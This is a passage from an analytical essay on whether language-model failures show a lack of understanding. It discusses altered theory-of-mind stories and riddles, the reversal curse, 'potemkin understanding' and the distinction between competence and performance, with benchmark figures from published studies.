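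$$\frac{a + b - 1}{a}.$$

On OpenToM, the model trained by reinforcement learning got 89.1% of the original stories right and 18.8% of the rewritten ones wrong. Even if all those errors were on stories it had first got right, it would have answered both versions correctly in about 70% of pairs, which is 79% of its original successes. The supervised model must have repeated at least 59% of its original successes on the rewritten stories. Neither model was merely giving familiar answers, but the supervised one may have done so much more often.

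Only one of the two models wrote out its reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show that the rewards alone made the difference. When the researchers used reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the model scored 78.7% on the original OpenToM questions, below the 83.1% from supervised training. About half of the remaining mistakes by the model that did reason in writing came from losing track of a person or object, and about 15% came from picking the wrong option after sound reasoning.

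### Altered riddles in 2026

Newer models solve many of the standard false-belief tests, but the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* describes even o1-mini as brittle when the stories change slightly. The clearest results on changed puzzles for models from 2026 come from the 30 riddles that Fascendini and colleagues altered to remove the trick. In one original riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because his horse is named Friday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes three days after Friday.

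Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. A hundred adults averaged 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions. Both groups read the question "How is this possible?", which invites a search for a trick even when nothing odd has happened, but it mostly didn't mislead the adults. The scoring also accepted unexpected answers that made sense.

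The models gave inventive answers to 82.7% of the original riddles but only 49.7% of the altered ones, so the change affected them. Fascendini and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that models don't check whether a problem's content calls for an inventive answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered most of the altered riddles literally. Each of the other eight models still gave inventive answers to more than a third of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops in accuracy. The failure thus persisted in leading models of early 2026, at least with extended reasoning turned off, as it was for all nine.

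Models also get easy, unaltered questions wrong. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam tests whether a model gets easy questions right every time, and the best score in December 2026 was 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). Some errors on altered riddles are probably similar slips, but slips alone wouldn't explain why about nine in ten of the models' errors on those riddles came from looking for a trick.

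## Does recalling a fact in only one direction show that it was not understood?

In 2023 GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but it couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Researchers had altered the riddles, but here the fact stayed the same and only the direction of the question changed. Anyone who understands that she is his mother can see that he is her son, so the failure suggests that the model had memorised words without understanding them.

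Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported this example in *The Reversal Curse* and named the failure. A model shows the reversal curse when it has learned "A is B" but can't answer a question that asks for A given B.

### Invented facts and famous parents

Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what text GPT-4 was trained on, so Berglund and colleagues also used facts they had made up, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts that put the description before the name and 30 that put the name first, each in 30 wordings. They included another 30 facts in both orders to help the model learn that such statements can be reversed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when they asked about the first two groups in new wordings.

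| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |

The 50% score is low partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly. That requirement doesn't explain the 0% score, because those questions supplied the description and asked only for the name. Picking one of 30 names at random would have scored about 3%.

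A model might have learned something about the reverse direction without learning enough to answer. To test this, the researchers compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training facts. They found no detectable difference in 12 training runs across four sizes of GPT-3. Training on a dataset about ten times larger didn't help either.

For real facts, they asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It succeeded 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent and asked for a child, it named the celebrity in 33% of pairs, even though it had ten attempts at each and needed only one right answer. Because the pairs include only parents GPT-4 had already named, the 33% should be compared with 100%, not 79%.

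Choosing the pairs this way favours the forward direction, because a fact that GPT-4 could recall only from the parent's name never entered the list. Celebrities' names are also far more common in text than their parents' names. People might find the second question harder too, but the study didn't test them. The invented facts are much better evidence because they avoid both the selection bias and the difference in how common the names are.

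### What happens when the fact is in the prompt?

Berglund and colleagues also put each invented statement in the prompt and asked GPT-3 to reverse it, after three worked examples. All four sizes of the model got between 97% and 100% right. So a model that can reverse a statement in its prompt will still almost certainly fail to recall the same statement in reverse after training on it. If such a model fails about as often as one that can't reverse statements at all, its failure is almost no evidence of whether it has that ability.

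Answering correctly when the statement is in the prompt doesn't prove much understanding either, because a model could copy whichever half the question leaves out. Even the smallest GPT-3, with 350 million weights, answered nearly perfectly. The result does rule out one explanation of the reversal curse, that models can never use a statement of the form "A is B" in both directions.

### Why training works in one direction

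A left-to-right model gives a sequence of tokens the probability

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

and training on a text raises the factors on the right. For "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*", these include the probability of the title given the name. No factor gives the probability of the name given the title, so training on this sentence never directly rewards the model for getting from the title to the name.

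The missing probability follows from others that the model learns. If $A$ is the name and $B$ the title, Bayes' theorem gives $P(A \mid B) \propto P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$, so one could go through every name and check which best predicts the title. But a model that answers at once cannot write out this search, and training on the sentence does not teach it to do the equivalent internally.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 proof by Hanlin Zhu and others that the reverse link stays weak in a simplified case, a left-to-right network with one layer. Training on "A is B" brings the probability of B given A close to one, while the probability of A given B never rises above the level of a random guess.

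If the direction of training causes the failure, models that learn in other ways should do better. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, which learned by filling in blanks. On reversed questions about invented people, GLM scored about 80% and Llama scored 0%. Masked diffusion models, which learn to restore randomly hidden tokens from the text on both sides, are also less prone to the reversal curse.

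Jeon and colleagues point out that filling in blanks doesn't fully explain this. Training on "[blank] is B" teaches a model to find A from a B that comes afterwards, but the reverse question is "B is [blank]", where B comes first. In their one-layer model, a B at position $j$ adds

$$\alpha_{ij}\,Y_{A,B}$$

to the score of A for a blank at position $i$. The stored number $Y_{A,B}$ measures how strongly B points to A, wherever the two words are. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ measures how much attention the blank pays to B. Training on one order raises $Y_{A,B}$, and the reverse question can use the same stored number if the blank pays enough attention to B. The two parts can come apart in larger models. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that reversal failures persist in diffusion models, and that after an edit to a stored fact the reverse question may still fail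 to reach it.

Even a model trained on much of the internet will not see every fact in both orders, because a few facts are very common in text and many are rare, as Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. They propose also training on each text backwards, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. Repetition in the training text can have a similar effect. *RECALL* (2025) reports that when a passage recurs, a model can recall earlier words from later ones, because the earlier words appear again after the later ones.

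### One concept, an order bias or two entries?

Left-to-right training can't be the whole explanation, because left-to-right models can learn to reverse facts under some conditions. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained such models on made-up facts in which a single symbol stood for each person. The models saw facts about one group of people in both directions and facts about another group in only one, then had to supply the missing direction. Their scores, the average of one divided by the rank of the right answer, were between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means the right answer always came first.

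The difficulty returns when the models have to work with names made of several tokens, as they do in ordinary text. Wang and Sun suggest that the network then represents Mary Stone in one way when it reads about her and in another when it is about to produce her name, and fails to bind the two into one concept. They also suspect that similar names interfere with each other. If $a$ and $b$ are the network's representations of two people, a training step of size $\eta$ changes the first by

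$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\lVert\alpha\rVert^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} - \eta\,(\alpha^{\top}\beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}.$$

Here $L$ is the model's error, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the patterns of activity that the two names produce. If the patterns overlap, the second term isn't zero, so correcting what the model has stored about one person also shifts what it has stored about the other. In a network the researchers designed to predict concepts instead of words, performance fell as more people shared part of a name.

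The binding account gives the most reason to doubt that the models understood the fact. If a network has no single representation of Mary Stone, it is harder to say that it has understood a fact about her.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues tested whether models fail on reversed questions because they haven't learned how "father" relates to "son" (*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, 2026). Suppose a model has learned that Adam is the father of Ben. "Who is the son of Adam?" requires knowing how the two words are related, but it mentions Adam first, as the training sentence did. "Who is the father of Ben?" keeps the word "father" and reverses only the order of the names. The researchers trained small models from scratch on invented families. With suitable training data, the models answered more than 95% of the first kind of question correctly. They did far worse when the question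 reversed the order, and just as badly with relations such as "friend", where there is no second word to learn.

This is good evidence that the models' trouble was with the order of the names. It also answers part of the worry about copying, since the fact about Adam was not in the prompt. The gap almost disappeared for facts about people's jobs, which the training text gave in both orders. Zhu and colleagues say they haven't shown that the same holds for models pretrained on ordinary text.

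Fixing a model's failure on reversed questions doesn't seem to merge the two directions into one stored fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained two models to restore hidden words. On reversed questions about invented celebrities, BERT-Large scored 86.4% and Google's Gemma 3 4B scored 45%, while a Gemma model with ordinary training scored close to zero. When the researchers never hid A, so that neither model had to produce it during training, both scored 0%. BERT's ability to use the words on both sides of a gap was therefore not enough for it to answer reversed questions.

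They then compared the activity inside each repaired model as it was about to answer a forward question and the matching reverse question. The two patterns were far apart, but a regular transformation might still have linked them, so the researchers subtracted one pattern from the other for each fact and trained a simple classifier to recognise such differences. In Gemma, the classifier couldn't distinguish them from differences between two unrelated facts. In BERT, it mostly confused them with differences between two facts about the same person. Both results are consistent with a model that stores "A is B" and "B is A" as separate entries. The classifier could detect only linear patterns, though, so a more complicated link remains possible.

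The binding and separate-entry accounts are fairly compatible, since a model that doesn't connect its two representations of a person would have to learn each direction separately. Zhu and colleagues' result limits what we can conclude from this, because a model can have separate entries for the two orders and still have learned how fathers relate to sons.

### Is the fact missing or only hard to reach?

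A model can give a wrong answer because it never stored the fact or because it can't retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these cases in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a study from Google Research and the Technion in Israel. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each linking two entities, and wrote ten questions about each fact. A direct question asks for the entity that comes second in the source text, and a reverse question asks for the one that comes first. For example, "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" is a reverse question, and the answer is Oasis.

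Each of 13 models answered every question eight times, both with and without thinking (writing out intermediate steps first). A question's grade $g(q)$ is the share of right answers among those that were clearly right or wrong. The definitions are

$$\text{encoded:}\ \ \exists\, q \in E_f \ \text{with}\ g(q) > 0.5, \qquad \text{known:}\ \ g(q) > 0.5 \ \ \text{for all}\ q \in Q_f .$$

The set $E_f$ contains two tasks that supply the original Wikipedia text up to the missing answer. One asks the model to continue the text and the other ends in a question. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either task without thinking. The set $Q_f$ contains two direct and two reverse questions without that context, and a model must pass all four to count as knowing the fact.

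GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts on direct questions. Part of this gap comes from the definitions. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would pass at least one of two tests 99% of the time, but all four only 66% of the time. Comparisons between direct and reverse questions don't have this problem. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions.

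This disadvantage disappeared in multiple-choice versions with four options. Nine models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

That conclusion goes further than the result supports. When "Oasis" is among the options, a model can go from Oasis to the Boardwalk, the direction it learned, then do the same for the other bands and choose the best match. The definition of encoding doesn't establish the conclusion either, because both of its tasks give the first entity and require the second. A model with no link from the Boardwalk to Oasis could still encode the fact and recognise the right option.

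Thinking raised GPT-5's recall by 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, narrowing the gap between them from 9 points to 2. In models trained to think, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall without it, and at most 20% of those they hadn't encoded. Since each question needs only one fact, Calderon and colleagues believe thinking mainly helps models find what they have stored. A model could also use thinking to list several bands and check where each one started. Either way, failing to answer without thinking is weak evidence that GPT-5 lacks the fact.

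For the invented facts, however, Berglund and colleagues found no sign that the description made the right name any more likely, so those models probably never stored a link from the description to the name.

### Can every sentence be turned round?

"A is B" is shorthand for many different relations, and only some of them can be reversed. If Ann is a doctor, "Ann" is still a poor answer to "Who is a doctor?", and someone who says that knowledge is power isn't saying that power is knowledge. A model that learned to reverse every sentence would learn many falsehoods. Some tendency not to reverse sentences is therefore sensible, and a model has to learn which relations can be reversed.

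This objection doesn't explain the main results. Berglund and colleagues meant each invented description to fit exactly one person. Calderon and colleagues checked their questions with web searches and discarded any fact whose questions had more than one answer. The objection is stronger against the celebrity test, since a parent can have several children. The ten attempts were meant to allow for this, but a model might still name the same sibling every time.

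Reversing a sentence can change its purpose even when the reversal is valid. "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space" describes her, while "The first woman in space was Valentina Tereshkova" answers a question about the history of space travel. Coda-Forno and colleagues therefore accept that a model needn't represent the two sentences identically, but they still expect the representations to be more closely linked than those of two unrelated facts.

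### Do people recall facts in both directions?

People are slower to recite the alphabet backwards, and few can recite a poem that way. But in most of the experiments Kahana reviews in *Associative symmetry and memory theory*, people who had studied pairs of words were about equally good at recalling either word from the other. Kahana and Caplan (2002), in *Associative asymmetry in probed recall of series lists*, found that forward recall was better once people had to learn groups of three words or longer lists.

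The exceptions among pairs are more relevant to language models. When people repeatedly practise seeing the first word and producing the second, they recall the second word more easily than the first. In one experiment that Kahana describes, people practised this way for 15 rounds on pairs they already knew. When the test then switched direction, they answered almost as slowly as they had at the start. Next-token training resembles this kind of practice, so we would expect people under similar conditions to show some asymmetry. But these people became slower, whereas GPT-3 scored zero, and Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark.

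People also form reverse links that nobody has taught them. In *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, Navarro and Wasserman (2025) had people learn which colour pattern to choose after seeing an object, and which object to choose after seeing a pattern. In some trials, reversing an earlier pairing would lead a person to the wrong choice. People who never saw a pairing that worked in both directions got 54% of these trials right, compared with 71% of similar trials in which reversal would not mislead them. An earlier study by the same researchers found no such effect in four pigeons. The evidence is indirect because nobody had to recall a pairing backwards, but the lower accuracy is hard to explain unless people had formed the reverse link.

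Psychologists have long disagreed about whether a person who learns a pair of words stores one association or two, one for each direction. If the two were independent, success in one direction should barely predict success in the other. Kahana tested each pair twice and found that recall in the two directions was almost perfectly correlated, which suggests a single association. Aenugu and Huber object that differences between people and between word pairs can make recall look symmetric, because someone with a good memory will tend to do well on both tests. So it isn't certain that people have the single, direction-free association that Coda-Forno and colleagues failed to find in their models.

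If people do store a fact as two entries, one for each direction, then doing so can't by itself show a lack of understanding. Understanding a sentence is also different from storing it. Someone with severe amnesia may follow a conversation and recall none of it an hour later, and we don't conclude that they misunderstood it. The reversal curse is strong evidence about what training stores, and in models such as GPT-5 it may partly reflect trouble retrieving what is stored. But it is weak evidence about what a model understands when the fact is in its prompt.

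A critic could reasonably set a higher standard and say that understanding a fact includes connecting it with everything it is about. By that standard, the fine-tuned GPT-3 had not understood who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, because it had learned something about Uriah Hawthorne but showed no detectable sign of having learned anything about the music.

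## Does misapplying a concept show that a correct definition was empty?

Models can also state a rule correctly and then break it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyme scheme is. It answered that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem missing the last word of its third line. The first line ended in "out", and GPT-4o filled the gap with "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered no.

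They call this combination "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give". But GPT-4o may have tried to rhyme the missing word with the wrong lines. The second and fourth lines end in "frost" and "lost", which sound much more like "soft".

### What can a few questions certify?

A haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. A teacher can't test a pupil on every possible poem, but a definition and a few examples are usually enough to show whether the pupil understands the concept, because people misunderstand haiku in only a few ways. A pupil who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one poem will reveal the mistake.

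To make this precise, Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that labels every relevant string, such as a poem or a definition, as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of all interpretations that people might have. A keystone set $S$ is a smallest set of questions for which

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \ \text{for all } x \in S \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f = f^*.$$

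A person who answers every question in the keystone set $S$ correctly must therefore have the right interpretation. A model might answer them all correctly and still have the wrong one, because it might misunderstand the concept in a way that no person does. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that the Russian minister Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

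Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams written for people are valid tests of models if models and people have the same possible interpretations of a concept. That condition is stronger than it needs to be. A model could misunderstand concepts in many ways that people don't, and the exam would still work as long as the model couldn't pass with any of those misunderstandings. Discrediting the exam requires finding models that pass it and then misuse the concept. Even then, the exam would show something, since, as they accept, a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on further questions of the same kind.

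The definition also allows no mistakes, because one wrong answer makes $f$ differ from $f^*$. By this definition, a poet who miscounts the syllables of a single line doesn't have the correct interpretation of "haiku". The framework thus assumes that a person who understands a concept never misapplies it, but a critic of models needs to argue for this step from performance to competence.

### How often did models misuse what they could define?

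The main experiment covered 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Seven models defined each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The researchers then set three kinds of task and counted the errors on concepts the model had defined correctly:

- To test classification, they asked whether an example was a true instance of the concept.
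- To test generation, they asked for a new example under extra conditions, such as a theme of friendship and the word "gravity".
- To test editing, they asked for a change that would make something an instance of the concept or stop it from being one, such as filling a gap in a haiku.

They also measured what they call incoherence. Nine models each wrote five true and five false examples of every concept, such as pairs of words that are or aren't near rhymes. In a separate conversation, each model then judged whether each of its examples was a true one. They counted it as incoherence when the model's judgment didn't match what the example was meant to be.

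Another automated test started from exam questions that a model had answered correctly. The model wrote five related questions, answered them, produced a version of each answer with a subtle error, and then graded its own answers. The first three columns of the table show the percentage of errors, and the last two show the percentage of mismatches.

| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing | Own examples | Own answers |
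|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 23 | 29 | 31 | 18 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 38 | 35 | 32 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29 | 38 | 36 | 7 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24 | 39 | 52 | 2 | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29 | 43 | 36 | 10 | 41 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 | 5 | 43 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33 | 62 | 52 | 7 | 41 |
| o1-mini | – | – | – | 8 | 33 |
| o3-mini | – | – | – | 2 | 33 |

Some of these figures are half those that Mancoridis and colleagues report. On yes/no questions, where guessing is right half the time, they doubled the error rate so that 1 would stand for guessing. Critics complain that this makes the failures look larger. Doubling makes sense if a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, because its error rate is then $(1-k)/2$, and twice that is the share it guessed. But a reader who sees the overall "potemkin rate" of 0.55 for classification will probably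 think that models got 55% of the questions wrong, when the true figure is about 28%.

The complaint doesn't apply to generation and editing, because the researchers did not double the error rates for those tasks. For instance, GPT-4o's rate of 0.78 for generating examples in game theory means it failed on seven of nine. The overall error rate of 40% on both tasks is therefore unaffected.

### Were the tasks harder than the definitions?

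Some tasks required much more than knowing the concept. In a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, two players choose their actions at random with fixed probabilities, and neither can gain by changing only their own probabilities. One can memorize that definition, but the generation task asked for a game in whose equilibrium the first player picks the first action with a given probability, such as 0.3. If each player has two actions, building such a game means choosing the second player's payoffs so that both of that player's actions have the same average payoff, which takes some algebra. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed on every one of these game theory items. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on only about two in nine, so the tasks were possible, but a failure could come from the algebra rather than from misunderstanding the concept.

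The results for psychological biases suggest a problem with the labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when it wrote examples of biases or edited posts to add or remove one, but it misclassified 31% of posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The correct label was the majority view of three psychologists, and whether a stranger's post shows "catastrophizing" is partly a matter of judgement. The model's definitions were hardly empty, since it could write examples of the biases when asked.

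The study didn't give people the same tests, so we don't know how much these difficulties matter. Mancoridis and colleagues instead use examples to argue that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes. Some are convincing, such as a Mistral model that defined a near rhyme and then offered "glow" and "leather". But they chose these examples to show unhuman mistakes, so we can't tell from them what share of the errors are unhuman.

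In one example from the automated test, Claude Sonnet 4 made a mistake that plenty of people who can define a second cousin would also make by losing count of the generations. It wrote a question about two people, one whose father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather, and correctly answered that they are third cousins. When it graded this answer, it marked it wrong and gave "second cousins" instead. Second cousins are grandchildren of siblings, but these two are great-grandchildren of siblings, which makes them third cousins.

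The general claim that people who can define a concept can use it is also doubtful. Students memorise definitions for exams, and adults who know what makes a number even sometimes misjudge particular numbers. Mancoridis and colleagues partly concede this when they say that we may not trust a student who states the quadratic formula until the student has applied it a few times. They therefore simulated a stricter keystone that also required four correct classifications. The share of concepts on which a model then got all ten further questions right rose from 0.19 to 0.40. They call the gain modest, but a model with an independent 90% chance of getting each question right would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

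The most serious of these criticisms is that there is no human comparison. The models still made the errors, but only a few chosen cases support the claim that the errors are unlike those humans make.

### Why would a model reject its own example?

Mancoridis and colleagues asked whether models had a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept or conflicting ideas of it. A model with a consistent mistake, such as believing that haiku had a 5-8-5 pattern, would write bad haiku and judge them correct. GPT-4o instead contradicted itself on about 32% of its examples, compared with the 50% expected from random answers. This is also a problem for their own framework, which gives each model a single function $f$. If GPT-4o treats a word as fitting the rhyme when it writes the poem but not when it judges it, no single function describes what it takes the concept to be.

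But someone can disagree with their own work while holding a single idea of the concept. A poet who writes a bad rhyme and then crosses it out has used the same idea of rhyme both times, more successfully the second time. Checking an answer is often easier than producing it. *UQ* (2025) reports that the gap between how well models answer questions and how well they check other models' answers tends to widen as models become more capable, although the trend is noisy. The gap could widen because models are getting better at checking, so a wider gap wouldn't mean that their understanding was getting worse.

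*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation of why the responses a model generates can differ from those it accepts as a judge. The probability a model gives to a response depends partly on how common that response is, whether or not it is correct. GPT-4 had similar trouble with ciphers, where it produced common sentences instead of correct ones. To correct for how common a response is, the paper subtracts how likely the model is to produce the same response when the prompt asks for an *incorrect* one. The corrected score better predicts what the model would accept as a judge. Training on this score raised the correlation between the model's two roles, generating and judging, by up to 27 points over the best earlier method.

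The reasoning models in the table disagreed with their own examples much less often, about 2% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The study included three reasoning models, though not the strongest of the time, so critics are only partly right that it left them out. But R1 failed on 52% of the editing tasks, and o3-mini disagreed with a third of its own grades in the automated test, so these results don't support the idea that reasoning solves the whole problem.

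Mancoridis and colleagues describe the automated rate as a lower bound because it misses cases where a model wrongly approves its own mistake. This is true only if every disagreement they count comes from misunderstanding the concept. A disagreement can also arise because the model wrote an ambiguous question, or tried to plant an error and didn't succeed. These are real failures, but they don't show that the model misunderstood what a second cousin is.

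### What do newer models do?

All the models in the table date from early 2025 or before, and the nearest evidence on newer ones comes from related tests. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, gave five models 4,618 definitions from an international standard, along with a falsified version of each. Some falsified versions left out a phrase, such as the mention of neural networks in the definition of a hyperparameter. All five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, did better on the false definitions than on the correct ones, and most of them rejected many correct definitions. The researchers had expected models to accept nearly all the correct definitions and miss many of the false ones. Opus 4.6 leaned towards accepting definitions, and often accepted one after pointing out a problem with it.

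This makes it unsafe to assume that newer models know definitions and struggle only to apply them. But the study measures how strictly a model judges definitions as well as what it knows. A standard's wording can be loose, and a model told to decide whether a definition is correct may object to a phrase that an engineer would accept. The same strictness could make a model reject its own good examples.

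In mathematics, *CORE* (2025) describes a gap closer to the one in the poem. When a model failed an exercise, the researchers asked it to describe the concept being tested, and it usually did so accurately. GPT-4o, for example, correctly restated a theorem about the rational roots of polynomials that it had failed to apply. Because the researchers asked only about exercises the model had failed, the experiment can't show how often a model that can state a theorem fails to apply it.

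Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested whether help can close such a gap. In stories about what people know, Llama 3.1 8B identified a character's mental state 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted the character's behaviour only 28.9% of the time, much worse than guessing between the two options. Such a model might recognise that a shopper doesn't know the milk is sour and still predict that she will put it back. When the prompt included a reminder of the character's mental state, the model's accuracy at predicting behaviour rose to 63.2%.

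So the model was better at using what it had recognised than its first score suggested. But 63.2% is only 13 points above guessing. Showing it a solved question about a related story raised its score for predicting behaviour to 66%, but lowered its score for judging behaviour from 26.2% to 14%. The model is small, and a reminder may help a larger one more. Saxena and colleagues rightly add that improvement with help doesn't prove that the model already had everything it needed.

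### Is the definition empty, or just poorly connected?

If the models had nothing behind their definitions, they should have failed nearly all the generation tasks, since hardly anyone writes a Shakespearean sonnet on a set theme by luck. Yet about 60% of the examples were correct, which counts strongly against the idea that the definitions were a mere facade. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) make a similar reply about the poem in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*. They point out that GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and spot the bad rhyme, so there was "not *nothing* behind the facade".

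They suggest that the mismatch arises because a model's abilities may be only loosely connected. In people, the abilities to explain a task, do it and find mistakes in it tend to go together, and the principles we state usually guide what we do. In a language model, separate mechanisms may support each ability. The reverse mismatch can also happen, when a model gets a sum right but then gives a wrong account of how it reached it. On this view, GPT-4o's good examples don't show that its definitions guided them. Its bad example also doesn't show that it lacked a mechanism for producing a better one, since it may have had one that other mechanisms overrode.

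Even so, the working sense of understanding requires correct answers across the cases a concept covers, and writing a poem is one of the main cases for ABAB. By that standard, GPT-4o's understanding was partial. It knew the rule and could compare two words, but it didn't reliably use both abilities when it had to choose a word. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* similarly calls models' understanding in use "real but uneven", which fits the evidence better than Mancoridis and colleagues' term, "illusion".

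The case against relying on definitions still holds, and it doesn't depend on how people would have done. The seven models gave about 211 correct definitions out of 224, and about 127 of those went with a correct example in the generation task. Even if every wrong definition went with a failed example, which is the assumption most favourable to definitions, learning that a model had defined a concept correctly would raise the chance that it could produce an example only from 57% to 60%. It would therefore be better to set the model an exercise than to ask it for a definition.

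## How can a missing ability be told from a failure to show it?

People often fail at things they know how to do, and linguists had to allow for this long before language models existed. Most readers get lost in a sentence like "The man who the boy who the students recognised pointed out is here", but Chomsky counted such sentences as grammatical in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). English allows a clause like "who the students recognised" to describe a noun, and no rule forbids putting one such clause inside another. Readers get lost because they run out of memory while they wait for the verbs. Chomsky called a speaker's knowledge of the language competence and the actual use of it performance.

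The memory explanation can be tested here, which matters because memory could be blamed for any mistake. "This is the cat that caught the rat that stole the cheese" also has one clause inside another, but the reader never has to hold an unfinished clause in mind. People follow this sentence easily, as they should if memory is the problem.

### Applying the distinction to machines

Firestone argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that researchers should allow for the possibility that a machine has an ability but fails to show it, as psychologists do with infants and animals. For example, babies watching a puppet show stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, so they probably drop their toys because they can't control their hands well, not because they know nothing about gravity.

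Firestone's main examples are networks that classify images. Some confidently label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". This mistake looks very unhuman, but the network has to pick from a fixed list of labels that doesn't include "meaningless pattern". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the network's labels, the people agreed with the network more often than expected by chance.

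Firestone, like Chomsky, defines competence as underlying knowledge. Millière and Rathkopf define it only by what a system could do under ideal conditions. Under their definition, a calculator with a flat battery is competent at addition, although it performs terribly. The drawback is that someone has to decide which conditions are ideal. If those conditions include every conceivable hint and tool, almost any system counts as competent at almost anything.

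Millière and Rathkopf call it "auxiliary oversight" to assume that a failure always shows a missing ability. An auxiliary factor is a cause of failure outside the ability being tested. They suspect that researchers who readily discount models' successes but rarely excuse models' failures do so because they reasonably want to avoid seeing human minds in machines.

They don't count how often this happens, and the record is more mixed than they suggest. Wu and colleagues checked that GPT-4 understood base 9 before judging its sums, and McCoy and colleagues were careful not to claim too much from failures on rare tasks. But the criticism does apply to Mirzadeh and colleagues, who attributed drops in scores on school math problems to a lack of logical reasoning when larger numbers in the problems explained some of the drops.

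Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, doubts that the distinction carries over directly to language models. Many human lapses come from temporary states such as distraction, and researchers can test the person again later. A failure caused by a badly chosen prompt isn't a lapse of this kind. Millière thinks the closer parallel is a model in which one mechanism could do the task but another interferes with it. The difference matters for theories of language but less for inferring a missing ability from failure, because a failure caused by either a bad prompt or a competing mechanism would have happened even if the model had the ability.

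### Does the test ask for something extra?

To test whether a model knows that "Rachelle had bought that chair" is better English than "Rachelle had bought that chairs", researchers can show it both sentences and tell it to answer 1 or 2, or they can compare the probabilities it gives to the two sentences. The question demands more, because the model also has to interpret it and connect its preference to a number.

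Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, none of them trained to follow instructions. They tested the models both by asking them directly and by reading off their probabilities. The models generally did better when tested by their probabilities. The Pythia and OLMo models were barely better than chance when asked directly.

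To compare models, Hu and Frank measured the gap between the methods in log odds:

$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{a_{\text{low}}}{1-a_{\text{low}}} - \log\frac{a_{\text{high}}}{1-a_{\text{high}}}$$

Here $a_{\text{low}}$ is accuracy on the version with fewer extra demands and $a_{\text{high}}$ is accuracy on the version with more. A model that scored 90% when judged by its probabilities and 50% when asked would have a gap of 2.2, while one that scored 95% and 85% would have a gap of 1.2. The gap tended to be smaller in larger models, though not in every family. OLMo 7B also showed its ability earlier in training when tested by the easier method on two other tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and completing grids of digits. A wrong answer to a question about grammar is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks grammatical knowledge when the model is small than when it is large.

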